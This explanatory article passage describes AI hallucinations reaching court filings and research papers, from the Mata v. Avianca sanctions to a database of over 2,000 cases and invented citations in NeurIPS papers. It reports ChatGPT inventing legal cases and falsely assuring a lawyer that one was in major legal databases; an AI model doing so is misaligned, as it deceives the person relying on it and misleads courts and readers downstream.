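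Avianca's lawyers could not find several of the decisions, and the judge ordered Mata's lawyers to produce them. They filed opinions that ChatGPT had also invented. Schwartz had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, was real, and it had replied that the case was in major legal databases. In June 2023 the judge, P. Kevin Castel, imposed a single $5,000 fine on Schwartz, his firm and the colleague who had signed the brief. He also ordered them to write to the judges whose names ChatGPT had put on the invented opinions.

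Schwartz tried to check the cases, but he asked the chatbot that had invented them. The opposing lawyers stopped the false cases from going further by looking for them in an independent source. Most people who repeat a chatbot's answer have no opponent with a motive to check it.

#### What the count of court cases shows

In *AI Hallucination Cases* (May 2025), Willison wrote that he had naively expected the publicity around the first such case to deter other lawyers. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, has since collected many more cases in a public database. It listed 2,184 on 10 October 2026, including 1,492 in the United States, according to the legal software company Vaquill (2026). Earlier counts come from eDiscovery Today and from TinyApps' *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

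| Date | Cases listed | Added per day since the previous count |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June 2025 | 149 | |
| 16 December 2025 | 690 | 2.8 |
| 4 June 2026 | 1,545 | 5.0 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | 5.0 |

The pace rose sharply in late 2025 or early 2026 and has been steady since. These dates mark when the database reached each total, not when the filings were made, so a burst of additions could also reflect a search for older decisions.

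Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, includes decisions in which the court found or implied that a party relied on invented material, typically a false citation, and discussed the matter in more than a passing reference. It also includes some decisions in which the use of AI was only alleged, and Charlotin calls including them a judgment call. He notes that the full number of false citations in court filings is necessarily larger than the database shows.

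The cases show that invented answers reach official documents often enough to occupy courts every day. We can't calculate what share of AI-assisted filings contain invented citations, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants prepare with AI. The number of cases grew nearly fifteenfold in 16 months, but the share may not have changed if AI-assisted filings grew just as fast. If those filings grew faster, the share may have fallen, perhaps partly because of the early publicity.

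The database also leaves out false citations that nobody noticed and those in disputes settled before a judge could comment. Better detection could account for part of the growth in cases. eDiscovery Today doubts this, because better detection should also have turned up a similar number of cases from 2023 and 2024. But lawyers who have learned to look for false citations will check current briefs and have little reason to reopen old files. More use of AI and closer checking have probably both contributed.

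Software designed for lawyers reduces the problem but does not eliminate it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues, who found that legal research tools with document retrieval hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. It also mentions court rules that now require filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist. These rules make filers responsible for the check that Avianca's lawyers made, even when the opponent does not check.

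#### Research papers and other lasting records

Invented references have also reached published research. In January 2026 GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, reported about 100 invented citations in roughly 50 papers, about 1% of the more than 4,800 that reviewers had approved for NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. The true share could be higher, because GPTZero counted only citations it had confirmed as false. The company also benefits from publicity about the problem.

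A false reference puts an invented work in the permanent literature, even if the paper's results are unaffected, and a later author may copy it without looking it up. GPTZero's count does not show whether anyone has. Courts have a related problem because a judge who sanctions a lawyer for citing invented cases often has to name them in a published opinion. UNC Law Library discusses how legal databases have chosen to represent these cases. Without a clear label, a search for an invented case might return what looks like a real citation to it.

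There is the least evidence for the last step, in which a model learns or retrieves an answer that another model invented. Audits have shown that chatbots repeat false claims from web pages, including a mistaken report in a reputable newspaper, so they could also repeat an invented answer that a user had published. To show that this had happened, a researcher would need the original conversation, the page where the user published the answer, and a later reply that drew on that page. The conversation is usually private, and people who copy an answer from a chatbot seldom say so.
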